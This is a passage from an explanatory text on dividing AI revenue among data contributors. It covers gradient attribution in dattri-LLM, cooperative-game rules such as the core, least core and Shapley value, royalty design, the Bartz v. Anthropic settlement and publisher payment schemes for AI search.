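*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for gradient attribution and reports running it on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. The 110-billion-parameter model appears to be the largest language model with published gradient attribution as of late 2026.

At the top of that range, a single gradient has 110 billion entries and takes up 220 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Hessian would have about $10^{22}$ entries. The library therefore stores the two factors of each layer's gradient instead of their product when they take up less space, and compresses each factor to 64 numbers by random projection, so an item needs at most 4,096 numbers per layer. One of its methods, EK-FAC, replaces the Hessian with products of much smaller matrices, one pair per layer. With these savings, four H200 chips with 141 gigabytes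 of memory each could handle the 110-billion-parameter model. None of the three other libraries that Liu and colleagues tested could do this.

That run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, the figure used earlier for an advanced model, is 76 million times as large. The experiment measured speed and memory, but no one checked the scores against retraining.

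Liu and colleagues did check accuracy on GPT-2 and on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for 16 steps on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. On GPT-2, their best method had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the repeated runs. That method used the AdamW formula with uncompressed gradients, whereas the 110-billion-parameter runs used simpler scores. The results of Deng and colleagues also suggest that the agreement would be lower in a run longer than 16 steps.

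Storage need not be an obstacle to paying contributors, because the developer can keep a running sum of each contributor's gradients instead of a record for every training sequence. An influence score is linear in the item's gradient, so the score of a contributor's summed gradient equals the sum of its individual scores. Suppose a model has 300 layers and each record holds 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer, or about 2.5 megabytes. Keeping a record for every 512-token sequence in 20 trillion tokens would take about 96 petabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the text. Keeping one for each of 100,000 contributors would take about 250 gigabytes.

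The computation is harder to avoid, because calculating a gradient for every token takes about as many operations as training on those tokens once. Training ten models on the diagonal path takes about as much computation as five full runs, and scoring all their data would add at most five more. A developer can reduce the scoring computation by using a random sample of each source.

### Adding item scores into a contributor's total

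Scores with a correlation of only 0.276 for single items may still be useful for payments, because a publisher's share is a sum over many items and some of the errors may cancel. If each score equals the item's true value plus an independent random error, a correlation of 0.276 means that the standard deviation of the errors is about 3.5 times that of the values. The percentage error in a contributor's total then falls with the square root of the number of items, so with 10,000 items it is a hundredth of the error for one.

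Larger archives don't necessarily make it easier to tell contributors of equal size apart. If every archive is a random draw from the same population, true differences between totals average out as fast as the errors do, so the correlation between estimated and true totals stays the same as for single items. It improves with archive size only if the archives' average values differ. The table gives this correlation for contributors of equal size. In the last column, the archives' average values vary a tenth as much as the values of single items do.

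| Items per contributor | Archives alike on average | Archives differ on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The linear datamodeling score tests sums of this kind, and its results fit the middle column. Yang and colleagues summed scores over random subsets of their digits and found a correlation of only 0.164 with the measured losses, although noise in training each model may explain part of the shortfall. Random subsets resemble one another far more than a news archive resembles a cookery site, so this test probably understates how well the sums would work for contributors. It also can't replace removing one publisher's whole archive and retraining.

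Errors that an archive's items have in common do not cancel at all. In the single-number model, suppose a contributor holds a fraction $p$ of the readings, which average $a$, and everyone else's average $b$. Removing the contributor changes the model's prediction by $p(a-b)$. The influence formula, summed over its readings, estimates the change as

$$p(1-p)(a-b).$$

With ten million readings, the estimate for each one is accurate to about one part in ten million. But the sum of a contributor's estimates is 1 per cent too small if the contributor has 1 per cent of the data, and 70 per cent too small if it has C's share of the text. This is because each reading's score is calculated as if all the others stayed, including the rest of the same archive.

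*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient methods and methods based on text similarity both assume that removing a group changes the model by the sum of its members' separate effects. The paper's own method makes the same assumption. It learns small adjustments to a frozen model that imitate training on each of many overlapping subsets, then looks for the few items that best explain the adjustments. On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters trained from scratch, it had the best linear datamodeling score and was more than 12 times as fast as the strongest alternatives. Since its training procedure rewards adjustments that add up, its success does not show that the effects of whole archives add up.

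Whether the missing 70 per cent counts as an error depends on the sharing rule. Aumann–Shapley prices multiply a marginal effect by a quantity, so the sum over items is the right thing to estimate at each point on the path. The owner-level Shapley value and the owner's leave-one-out value depend on the effect of removing the whole archive, so for them the sum has an error that grows with the contributor's size.

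Other shared errors come from the training run. A formula that assumes the wrong optimiser produces larger errors for some kinds of text than for others. If one publisher's text all comes early, its scores are the least accurate, because the most training steps follow it. Shuffling the data removes the second problem, but a developer may choose to train on general text first and specialist text later. That developer could check the totals by repeating the run without one or two of the largest archives, which takes roughly one extra run for each.

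## Whether contributors would accept their shares

A contributor can refuse a share even if the developer estimated it accurately. The contributor might train a model on its own data, join a smaller group, or decide that licensing isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, regulators of public utilities have long asked whether a set of prices would leave any group of customers better off with its own supplier.

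### The stand-alone test

Under the *stand-alone test*, no group of customers should pay more than it would cost to serve that group alone. A group that pays more is subsidising everyone else. Gerald Faulhaber's *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises* (1975) defined cross-subsidy rigorously, and regulators still cite it. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005), he wrote that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, pairs the stand-alone test with an *incremental cost test* in *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*. The second test checks whether a service pays at least what it adds to the total cost. If the charges add up to the total cost, any group that pays more than its stand-alone cost leaves the other customers paying less than they add.

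Cost shares have to be tested for groups of services as well as for each service alone. By the Tennessee Valley Authority's figures, a system for navigation and flood control without power would have cost $301.6 million. Suppose the agency had charged $163 million for navigation, $140.5 million for flood control and $109.1 million for power. Each service would pay less than its stand-alone cost, but navigation and flood control together would pay $303.5 million, which is $1.9 million more than a system for just those two. Power would pay $1.9 million less than the $111.0 million it adds to the total cost. An equal split of about $137.5 million each would charge no service or group more than its stand-alone cost, so the test can leave a lot of room for choice.

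### The core

For value, the test says that no group of contributors should receive less than it could produce alone. The divisions that pass form the *core*. If $x_i$ is the share of contributor $i$, they satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every group } S.$$

In the running example, the stand-alone values add up to 5.060, but there is only 3.162 to share. Every rule that balances the budget therefore fails the stand-alone test, whatever fairness axioms it satisfies. The incremental version shows the same conflict. A would have to receive at least 1.000, but any share above 0.162 would leave B and C with less than the 3.000 they could earn together.

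The core is also empty when returns diminish, unless each contributor adds the same amount to whichever group it joins. Outside that exception, the full model is worth less than the sum of the stand-alone values, because no contributor adds more when it joins others than it would add alone, and at least one adds less.

*Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) describes a check based on the Bondareva–Shapley theorem that works for any value function. It compares the value of the full model with the smallest total payment that would satisfy every group. In the running example, that payment is 5.060, which is 60 per cent more than the model earns.

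The test is easy to pass when returns are increasing. If a model trained on $T$ units were worth $T^2$, the three contributors could earn 1, 4 and 49 alone, and the pairs could earn 9, 64 and 81. The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley shares for this model (10, 20 and 70) and the serial shares (3, 11 and 86) are all in the core.

Passing the test can also mean paying some contributors nothing. One example is the model that is worth 1 and needs an image archive and text from either of two suppliers. The archive and one text supplier could earn 1 without the other, so the other must get zero. This applies to both text suppliers, so the archive gets everything. The owner-level Shapley value instead gives the archive two-thirds and each text supplier a sixth. The core is a reasonable prediction of how competition between two replaceable suppliers would affect their price, but a doubtful standard of fairness,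 since the model is worthless without text.

### The least core

If no division satisfies everyone, one can look for the division that comes closest. The *least core* contains the divisions that minimise the largest shortfall $e$ of any group:

$$\min e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i + e \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every group } S.$$

Yan and Procaccia (2021) propose the least core for valuing data in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*. They describe $e$ as the smallest subsidy to each group that would make a division stable. In the running example, $e$ is 0.633, and only one division achieves it.

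| Rule | A | B | C | Largest shortfall of any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | 0.367 | 0.782 | 2.013 | 0.633 |
| Owner-level Shapley value | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 | 0.718 |
| Aumann–Shapley prices | 0.316 | 0.632 | 2.214 | 0.783 |
| Serial rule | 0.577 | 0.829 | 1.756 | 0.890 |

The least core equalises shortfalls in money rather than percentages, so A loses 63 per cent of its stand-alone value and C loses 24 per cent. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) leaves the full set of contributors out of the constraints, which allows $e$ to be negative when there is value to spare. In the all-or-nothing translation model, $e$ is then −0.5, and each supplier gets 0.5 more than it could earn alone.

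The least core often contains many divisions, and Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, the *egalitarian least core*. It satisfies budget balance, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not additivity. They consider this a minor loss, because a developer can score the model on the whole test set at once instead of adding up separate scores. This argument is weaker when the value is income, because the developer can then change the shares by merging its products' accounts.

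Exact computation needs the value of every group, so Yan and Procaccia solve the problem for a random sample of groups. They prove that, with probability $1-\Delta$, a sample of the order of $(n + \log(1/\Delta))/\delta^2$ groups is enough to leave at most a fraction $\delta$ of all groups with a shortfall above $e$. This is far fewer than the total number of groups, but contributors don't form coalitions at random. One of the groups left short could be the news publishers, who might well act together.

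Most experiments with the least core have tested whether it can rank data. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's tests and found that the least core identified the most valuable records better than the Shapley value did, but performed similarly or worse at everything else. The Shapley value's detection rate for mislabelled emails was about 50 per cent higher. They also doubted that the scores could set payments, because most records scored close to zero and a second run could reorder many of them. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports that the least core's top-ranked records usually mattered more to the model than the Shapley value's, but that the Shapley value did better on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

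None of these experiments tested whether anyone would accept a payment. Yan and Procaccia's closest evidence comes from older behavioural studies of bargaining, in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divided money in markets. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content, so that no group of creators is systematically underpaid.

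### What a contributor gives up

Under the stand-alone test, a contributor either joins the group or goes alone. That fits a town that will build either its own reservoir or a shared one, but data is *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent another's. A can license its text to this developer, license it again to a rival, and still train a model of its own. If the licence is not exclusive and the models serve different customers, A keeps its full stand-alone value of 1.000 when it joins, so an empty core doesn't prevent an agreement.

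The objection fails if the licence is exclusive, since A must then count the fees it could have earned elsewhere. It also fails if the models compete, but competition changes what each group could earn by leaving. Suppose customers buy only the model trained on the most text, and the contributors who stay behind train a rival. A and B would earn nothing by leaving, separately or together, because C has more text than A and B combined. C would still earn 2.646 alone, 2.828 with A, and 3.000 with B. The core is then not empty, but A can get at most 0.162 and B at most 0.334, which leaves C with at least 2.666. None of the three budget-balanced rules pays C more than 2.214, so under any of them C would leave to earn 2.646 alone.

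Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, study firms that swap data, train their own models and compete for the same customers. An exchange is stable if no group of firms can withdraw, share only among themselves and all gain market share, even if the remaining firms respond by sharing all their data with one another. If every customer goes to the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists, though it may exclude some firms. For example, two firms that pool their data might each have half the market, and admitting a third, equally accurate firm would cut their shares to a third each. If customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, there may be no stable exchange, because a firm can gain from a lopsided deal that improves its model only slightly. Stability is restored if cooperating firms divide their revenue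 equally.

Because a model can be copied freely, a developer can also pay contributors in models. Sim, Zhang, Chan and Low proposed this in 2020, and Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, adapted it to relative improvements. In the original scheme, contributor $i$ receives a model of value

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N),$$

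where $\varphi_i$ is its Shapley value, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest Shapley value, and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how steeply the rewards differ. In the running example with $\rho = 0.65$, A gets a model worth 1.265, B one worth 1.732 and C the full model worth 3.162. No group could train a better model than the one its best-rewarded member receives. With $\rho = 1$, A's model would be worth only 0.772, and A would do better alone. The scheme suits hospitals that each want a diagnostic model, but a novelist would have little use for the reward.

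A contributor that grants even a non-exclusive licence may have to pay lawyers, spend time preparing files, or lose readers who ask the model instead of visiting its website. If the lost readers are worth 0.5 to A, then A would accept the serial rule's 0.577 but refuse the Shapley value's 0.471. However, A should count only the loss that its own text causes, because a model trained on B's and C's text may draw away some of A's readers anyway. Contributors who decide separately can therefore accept payments that leave the group worse off. If the model costs each contributor 1.2 in lost readers whether or not its own text is included, each would accept any positive payment, but together they would lose 3.6 and receive 3.162.

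### Joining as a private decision

Usually only the contributor knows what joining would cost it. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research project, studies how a buyer should pay contributors in this situation. The buyer announces a budget $B$ and a payment rule, and each contributor $i$, with private cost $c_i$, decides whether to join. The rule may depend on who joins and what the model is worth, but not on the costs. The question is whether there is a stable group, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The serial rule's incentive results concerned how much each contributor supplies when the sum to be shared grows with the data. Here each contributor chooses only whether to join, and the budget is fixed.

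One rule divides the whole budget among the contributors who join, in proportion to their Shapley values. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a case with four contributors in which no group is stable, even though returns diminish and more data never lowers the value. Contributors P, Q, R and S have costs of 25.0, 16.7, 33.3 and 20.0 per cent of the budget, respectively. S always wants to take part, while the other three keep joining and leaving in a cycle.

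| Taking part | Next move | Mover's payment if in (% of budget) | Mover's cost (% of budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S | Q joins | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| P, Q, S | P leaves | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Q, S | R joins | 34.2 | 33.3 |
| Q, R, S | Q leaves | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| R, S | P joins | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| P, R, S | R leaves | 32.7 | 33.3 |

When R leaves, P and S remain and the cycle starts again. Similar cases exist however small the costs are relative to the budget. But each move in the table gains the mover less than 1 per cent of the budget, so a one-year contract or a small switching cost would stop the cycle. The theorem shows that instability is possible, but not how common it would be.

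The other rule pays each member of group $S$ its marginal contribution as a fraction of the group's value:

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

If every cost is below the budget, this rule always has a stable group. An outsider $i$ gains by joining exactly when $(1 - c_i/B)\,v(S \cup \{i\}) > v(S)$, and a member gains by leaving exactly when the reverse inequality holds. Every profitable move therefore raises the product

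$$v(S) \prod_{j \in S}\left(1 - \frac{c_j}{B}\right).$$

The moves must end because there are finitely many groups, though the argument needs a small extra step for groups worth nothing. With the same four contributors, the moves end either at P and S, with 87 per cent of the value of a model trained on everyone's data, or at Q and S, with 77 per cent.

Anagnostides and colleagues compare stable groups with the best group that a buyer who knew every cost could afford. If no cost exceeds a fraction $\lambda$ of the budget $B$, every stable group is worth at least $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$ of the best group's value. This fraction is 47 per cent for $\lambda = 0.1$ and approaches one half as $\lambda$ shrinks. The bound holds because an outsider with cost $c_i$ would add at most $v(S)\,c_i/(B - c_i)$ to a stable group $S$. The costs of the best group total at most $B$, so when each is small,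 its members outside $S$ would together add at most about $v(S)$. The best value is therefore at most about twice $v(S)$.

No deterministic rule that ignores costs and always has a stable group can guarantee more than half of the value the buyer could have afforded. Suppose there are $2k$ equally useful archives, and half of them cost nothing to supply while each of the others costs slightly more than $1/(k+1)$ of the budget. The free archives join. If one of the others joined too, a rule that treats equal archives equally would give it at most $1/(k+1)$ of the budget, which is less than its cost, so it stays out. The buyer gets only $k$ archives, although it could have afforded all $2k$, because it spends the money on owners who would have joined for nothing.

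Marginal payments can leave much of the budget unspent. If A, B and C all join in the running example, they get 5, 11 and 45 per cent of it, and the developer keeps 39 per cent. With many small contributors of interchangeable text, the developer keeps half. Scaling the payments up to spend the whole budget would preserve the bound for any stable group, but the proof that such a group exists would no longer apply. Low payments can also be useful. If two archives with the same reports both join, each gets nothing, so one leaves to avoid its costs, without making the model worse.

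The number of moves needed to reach a stable group can grow exponentially with the number of contributors. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also study contributors who learn by trial and error until none would have done better on average by always joining or always staying out. When costs are small, the model's average value is still at least about half the best possible. This holds even for Shapley payments, whose weakness is that participation may never settle.

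These guarantees assume that more data never lowers the value and that returns diminish. In the all-or-nothing translation model, if both suppliers stay out, neither gains by joining alone, so having no suppliers is a stable outcome. If harmful data costs nothing to supply, no rule with nonnegative payments can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. If contributors choose which of their items to supply, the best possible guarantee falls to a fraction of order $1/\log m$ for $m$ items, even when the items' values simply add up.

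## From estimated shares to payments

The participation models of the last section assume that contributors know what they will receive if they join. They don't know this when their pay depends on an estimated share, because any error in the estimate changes their pay.

Suppose the developer in the running example pays A its owner-level Shapley value every year, but each year's estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. A still receives 0.471 on average. Economists often value an uncertain income at its mean minus $\alpha/2$ times its variance, where $\alpha$ measures the recipient's risk aversion. With $\alpha = 2$, A values this income at $0.471 - 0.09 = 0.381$. If joining costs A 0.4 in lost readers, A refuses. A would accept a fixed fee of 0.41, which would also cost the developer less on average. Both sides would therefore prefer the fixed fee, even though the Shapley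 rule is fair and the estimates are right on average.

### Fixed fees and royalties

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, analyse this choice for a music generator that trains on the catalogues of musicians and record labels. The developer offers creator $j$ a fixed fee $f_j$ and a royalty rate $\rho_j$ between 0 and 1, and pays

$$w_j = f_j + \rho_j v_j, \qquad v_j = \hat a_j \pi,$$

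where $\pi$ is the generator's revenue over some period and $\hat a_j$ is the catalogue's estimated contribution. If $a_j^*$ is the true contribution, the *informativeness* of the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}_j = \frac{\text{covariance of } \hat a_j \text{ and } a_j^*}{\text{variance of } \hat a_j}.$$

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the true contribution from the estimate. Suppose the estimate equals the true contribution plus an independent random error whose variance is four times that of the true contribution. The slope is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so a catalogue that scores 10 points above its average has probably contributed only 2 points more than its average. The slope is 1 for an estimate without error and 0 for a useless one.

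Let $V_j$ be the variance of $v_j$, and let $C_j$ be the covariance of $v_j$ with $a_j^* \pi$, the revenue truly due to the catalogue. Zhang and colleagues then look for the royalty rate that maximises

$$\rho_j C_j - \frac{\alpha_j}{2}\, \rho_j^2 V_j.$$

The first term is larger when payments rise and fall with true contributions. The second is a penalty for the risk the creator bears. If revenue doesn't depend on the contributions or their estimates, the best royalty rate is $\mathcal{I}_j/\alpha_j$, limited to the range 0 to 1. With $\alpha_j = 2$, an informativeness of 0.2 gives a rate of 10 per cent, and a perfect estimate gives 50 per cent.

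A developer that cares only about profit would pay no royalty at all. To get the creator's consent, it has to offer what the creator could earn without the licence, $\bar U_j$, plus compensation for risk. The expected payment is therefore

$$\bar U_j + \frac{\alpha_j}{2}\,\rho_j^2 V_j,$$

which is lowest when $\rho_j = 0$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a royalty needs some other justification, such as a regulator who wants payments to follow contributions.

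By the same formula, a creator's contribution doesn't determine its average earnings, even with a royalty. Suppose two labels each add 50 to the generator's revenue, but one could earn 10 elsewhere and the other 40. Their fixed fees are 10 and 40, whereas any rule with the symmetry axiom would pay them equally if they added the same amount to every group. In the model, generated music also takes listeners from human musicians, which lowers $\bar U_j$ and therefore the fee. In an appendix, a label with an irreplaceable catalogue can also bargain for part of the surplus.

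The royalty formula also gives different rates depending on the unit of money. Risk aversion is measured per unit of money, so $\alpha = 2$ for amounts in thousands of dollars describes the same person as $\alpha = 0.002$ for amounts in dollars. With an informativeness of 0.8, the royalty rate is 40 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. This happens because the criterion subtracts a cost in dollars from a covariance in squared dollars. The formula still supports the conclusion that better estimates justify higher royalties, but its exact percentages mean little.

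Royalties can also encourage better work. In an extension of the model, creators see the contract and then choose how much effort to make. Effort rises with the royalty rate up to a point, then falls as the risk outweighs the reward. For three illustrative creators, the best rate for encouraging effort was about 98 per cent, compared with at most 37.8 per cent under the formula. This applies only to future recordings, since a royalty cannot improve existing ones.

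### Tests on music catalogues

To measure informativeness, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Audio Open, a public audio generator, further on 475 tracks from 22 artists. They repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time. For each of 200 clips generated by the full model, they defined a catalogue's true contribution as the rise in the model's loss on that clip when the catalogue was left out. This leave-one-out value was positive for 97.6 per cent of the 4,400 pairs of catalogue and clip.

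They compared these values with two gradient-based estimates, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation across catalogues | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation across catalogues | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median change in score per unit of true contribution, ignoring sign | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogues with the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogues with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

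A wrong sign means that the method tended to give a catalogue more credit for the clips it had contributed less to. Some wrong signs may be due to chance, because the range of uncertainty around the correlation included zero for most catalogues, but a developer with the same data could not tell which ones. One 31-track classical catalogue had the wrong sign under EKFAC, yet under D-TRAK it was the only catalogue that ever qualified for a royalty-based contract.

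The two methods ranked catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of about 1,500. The developer could not remove this difference by scaling the scores to the sum being divided, because the factor varied between catalogues and changed sign for some.

By Zhang and colleagues' measure, each method closed about 10 per cent of the gap between no estimate and a perfect one. Closing half of the gap would take a 25- to 40-fold improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. They also tested two other methods, LoGra and TRAK, on a model that writes melodies and harmonies as symbols, with catalogues from 100 artists and 500 generated pieces per model. No catalogue qualified for a royalty-based contract under either method. They conclude that fixed fees suit nearly all creators for now.

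The evidence that the scores are noisy is strong, but the case for fixed fees is weaker. The tests measured errors clip by clip, whereas a royalty would cover a month or a year of output. Random errors would partly cancel over that time, as they do across the items of an archive. A constant bias would not cancel, and informativeness doesn't detect it, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the slope unchanged.

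Whoever computes the scores can also manipulate them. If creators report their own scores, they gain by moving each report towards their average score, which lowers the risk of their royalty without changing its expected value. Zhang and colleagues prove that no contract of this form with a positive royalty rate prevents this manipulation. They recommend that the platform compute the scores under the supervision of an auditor or a collecting society.

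Xu and colleagues propose a price that limits the damage from noise. A source earns

$$p \times \text{tokens} \times (1 + \beta \hat V),$$

where $p$ is a base price per token, $\beta$ sets the size of the quality premium, and $\hat V$ is a score between 0 and 1 that combines text quality with three estimates of training value. With $\beta = 0.5$, no error in the score can change a source's pay by more than half of the base price. But useless text still earns the base price, which breaks the dummy axiom. The score also depends on the other sources, because each ingredient is rescaled so that the worst source gets 0 and the best gets 1. If two sources score 2 and 4 on some ingredient, the rescaled scores are 0 and 1. Adding a third source that scores 0 raises the first source's rescaled score from 0 to 0.5, although its text is the same.

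### Payments for copying and training

The largest payment to authors so far was for piracy, not for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but the piracy was not. The class action covered only the piracy, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

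Every eligible title gets an equal amount after fees and expenses. About 500,000 titles qualify, so each gets about $3,000 before those deductions. The final amount is the fund divided by the number of claimed titles, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025). The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement site put the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, with about 70 per cent of each title's award in the first instalment.

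In cost-sharing terms, the players are books, and the value to be divided is the total of their legal claims. Because each book's claim is separate, the total is a sum, and the Shapley value, Aumann–Shapley prices and the leave-one-out value all give each book the worth of its own claim. The equal division follows if the claims are worth the same, which is a simplification, since American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A publisher's total then grows in proportion to its list, so it would gain nothing by splitting the list among several companies. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, according to an announcement quoted in Strauss's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and half of $3,000 for each comes to $21.1 million before fees.

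By default, the settlement divides the award for each trade or university press book equally between the author and publisher sides. This matches the Shapley split if a licence needs both sides' consent. If a book has two co-authors and all three parties must consent, the Shapley value would give each a third, but the settlement gives the publisher a half and each author a quarter. Adding a co-author therefore does not reduce the publisher's share, unlike splitting accounts in the translation example.

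Rights holders mostly accepted the terms. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports a claims rate of 91.3 per cent, 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, and 53 objections, all of which the judge overruled. This is evidence that rights holders preferred the payment to suing on their own, but weaker evidence of how they would want to divide a model's income. The payment per book is about 300 times the $10 that an average book-length of text would earn in the earlier calculation for Meta.

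Training licences usually have a fixed price. Zhang and colleagues describe existing music licences for AI as flat fees for a whole catalogue or genre. The closest precedent is the blanket licence of collecting societies such as ASCAP and BMI, which represent songwriters. A bar or broadcaster pays one fee for everything the society represents, without measuring what any song adds to its business. This avoids negotiating over individual works, but someone still has to divide the fee among the songwriters.

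Zhang and colleagues show that a uniform contract also drives away some creators, starting with those who have the best alternatives. They argue that these tend to be the distinctive ones, who are hardest to replace. India's government has considered a mandatory scheme. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that a working paper of 8 December 2025 would let developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for statutory royalties. According to *Generative AI Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, owners could not opt out, and developers would pay a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue into a central pool once they sold a product.

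A percentage of revenue determines the size of the pool, but not how it is divided. If participation is compulsory, there is also no test of whether contributors would accept their shares voluntarily, so they would have to take their objections to the officials who set the rate.

### Payments for use in answers

When a user asks a question, an AI search engine retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them. A page can contribute to that answer even if no model trained on it. Several companies now pay for this use, at very different prices. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) notes that the licensing market has no standard approach to pricing.

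Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, summarises a guide by Prebid, an advertising-technology organisation. The highest payments come from direct deals, which are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest publishing groups. A publisher charging $0.001 a page would have to supply 50 billion pages a year to earn as much. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets publishers set a flat price per request from an AI crawler. Like a flat rate per word, this pays the same for useless pages as for useful ones.

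Other schemes try to pay for contribution. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a pilot that bases payments on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that small and midsize sites received payments worth less than 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue, while one early participant earned more than $1 million a year. Without knowing the formula, publishers cannot tell whether such gaps reflect their contributions.

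The scheme closest to cost-sharing theory is Index, which the search company Parallel (2026) launched in May for websites that its AI agents use. Parallel estimates each source's Shapley value while the agent is working. It calls this the source's marginal contribution, but the two can differ. If two news sites both carry the only fact an answer needs, each has a marginal contribution of zero, like the duplicate archives earlier, but a Shapley value of half the answer's value.

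Shapley values are much easier to compute for answers than for training. An answer that draws on five pages has 31 nonempty groups of sources, and the developer can generate an answer from each group without training a model. Valuing those answers is still hard, and the announcement contains no formula for it. Fortune (2026) also notes that it is difficult to estimate which sources mattered most. A site that rewrites another site's reporting would take part of that site's payment, as copies do in training data.

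The Internet Licensing Collective, which signed Yahoo as its first licensee in November, avoids such estimates. It pays publishers for content in AI search, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The division takes into account how much content the product uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to the excerpt in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Using a page to check a fact may earn the publisher less than other uses. In effect, the collective sets prices by type of use, so a page can earn money even if the answer would have been the same without it.

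A company must also choose whether to pool its subscribers' fees before dividing them, as music streaming services already have. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and one plays artist P 90 times while the other plays artist Q 10 times. Spotify's pro-rata method pools the $20 and divides it in proportion to plays, so P gets $18 and Q gets $2. SoundCloud's user-centric method divides each subscriber's fee separately, so each artist gets $10. These $10 payments are also the artists' Shapley values if each subscriber would leave without their artist. An AI search engine that pools its subscription fees would similarly move money towards the sources that its heaviest users rely on.

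### Shapley royalties in theory and in court

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, combine the two kinds of payment. Their royalty compensates owners for training data, but the developer calculates it separately for each output. They define the value of a group of owners as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the group's works would generate that output. Each owner's share of the royalties is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values.

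Suppose a model trained without either of two owners' works has a 1 in 1,000 probability of producing a certain image. Adding only the first owner's works raises the probability to 1 in 100, adding only the second's leaves it at 1 in 1,000, and adding both raises it to 1 in 50. If the developer divides royalties by the gain over the model trained on neither, the second owner gets 12 per cent under the logarithmic measure and 26 per cent if the gain is measured in probability. The parties would therefore have to agree on the measure, as with the fraud filter. Since owners are the players, they could also increase their shares by splitting their works among accounts, as in the test with brand logos.

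American copyright judges have already used Shapley calculations to set royalties. When streaming services cannot agree on rates with songwriters and music publishers, the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets them. In the proceeding on rates for 2018 to 2022, known as *Phonorecords III*, experts on both sides presented Shapley models. Joshua Gans, for the publishers, argued that a streaming service needs songs and recordings equally, so publishers and record labels should have equal Shapley values. Leslie Marx, for Spotify, used a different model that supported lower rates. In 2019 the majority, with one judge dissenting, drew on figures from the rival models and raised the main rate in steps to 15.1 per cent of a service's revenue.

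In 2020 a federal appeals court set aside much of that decision in *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board*. It found that the judges had not given fair notice of their rate structure, had not adequately explained why they rejected an earlier settlement as a benchmark, and had changed the definition of revenue without showing they had the authority. None of these grounds was an objection to the Shapley value itself. When the case returned to them, the judges kept the 15.1 per cent rate.

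The Shapley models in that case had only a few players because they divided income among services, labels and publishers. Within the publishers' pool, the money for each song depends on its number of plays. Similarly, an AI developer could use Shapley values to divide revenue among broad kinds of training data, such as news, books and software, and then use a simpler measure to divide each kind's share among the owners of that data.
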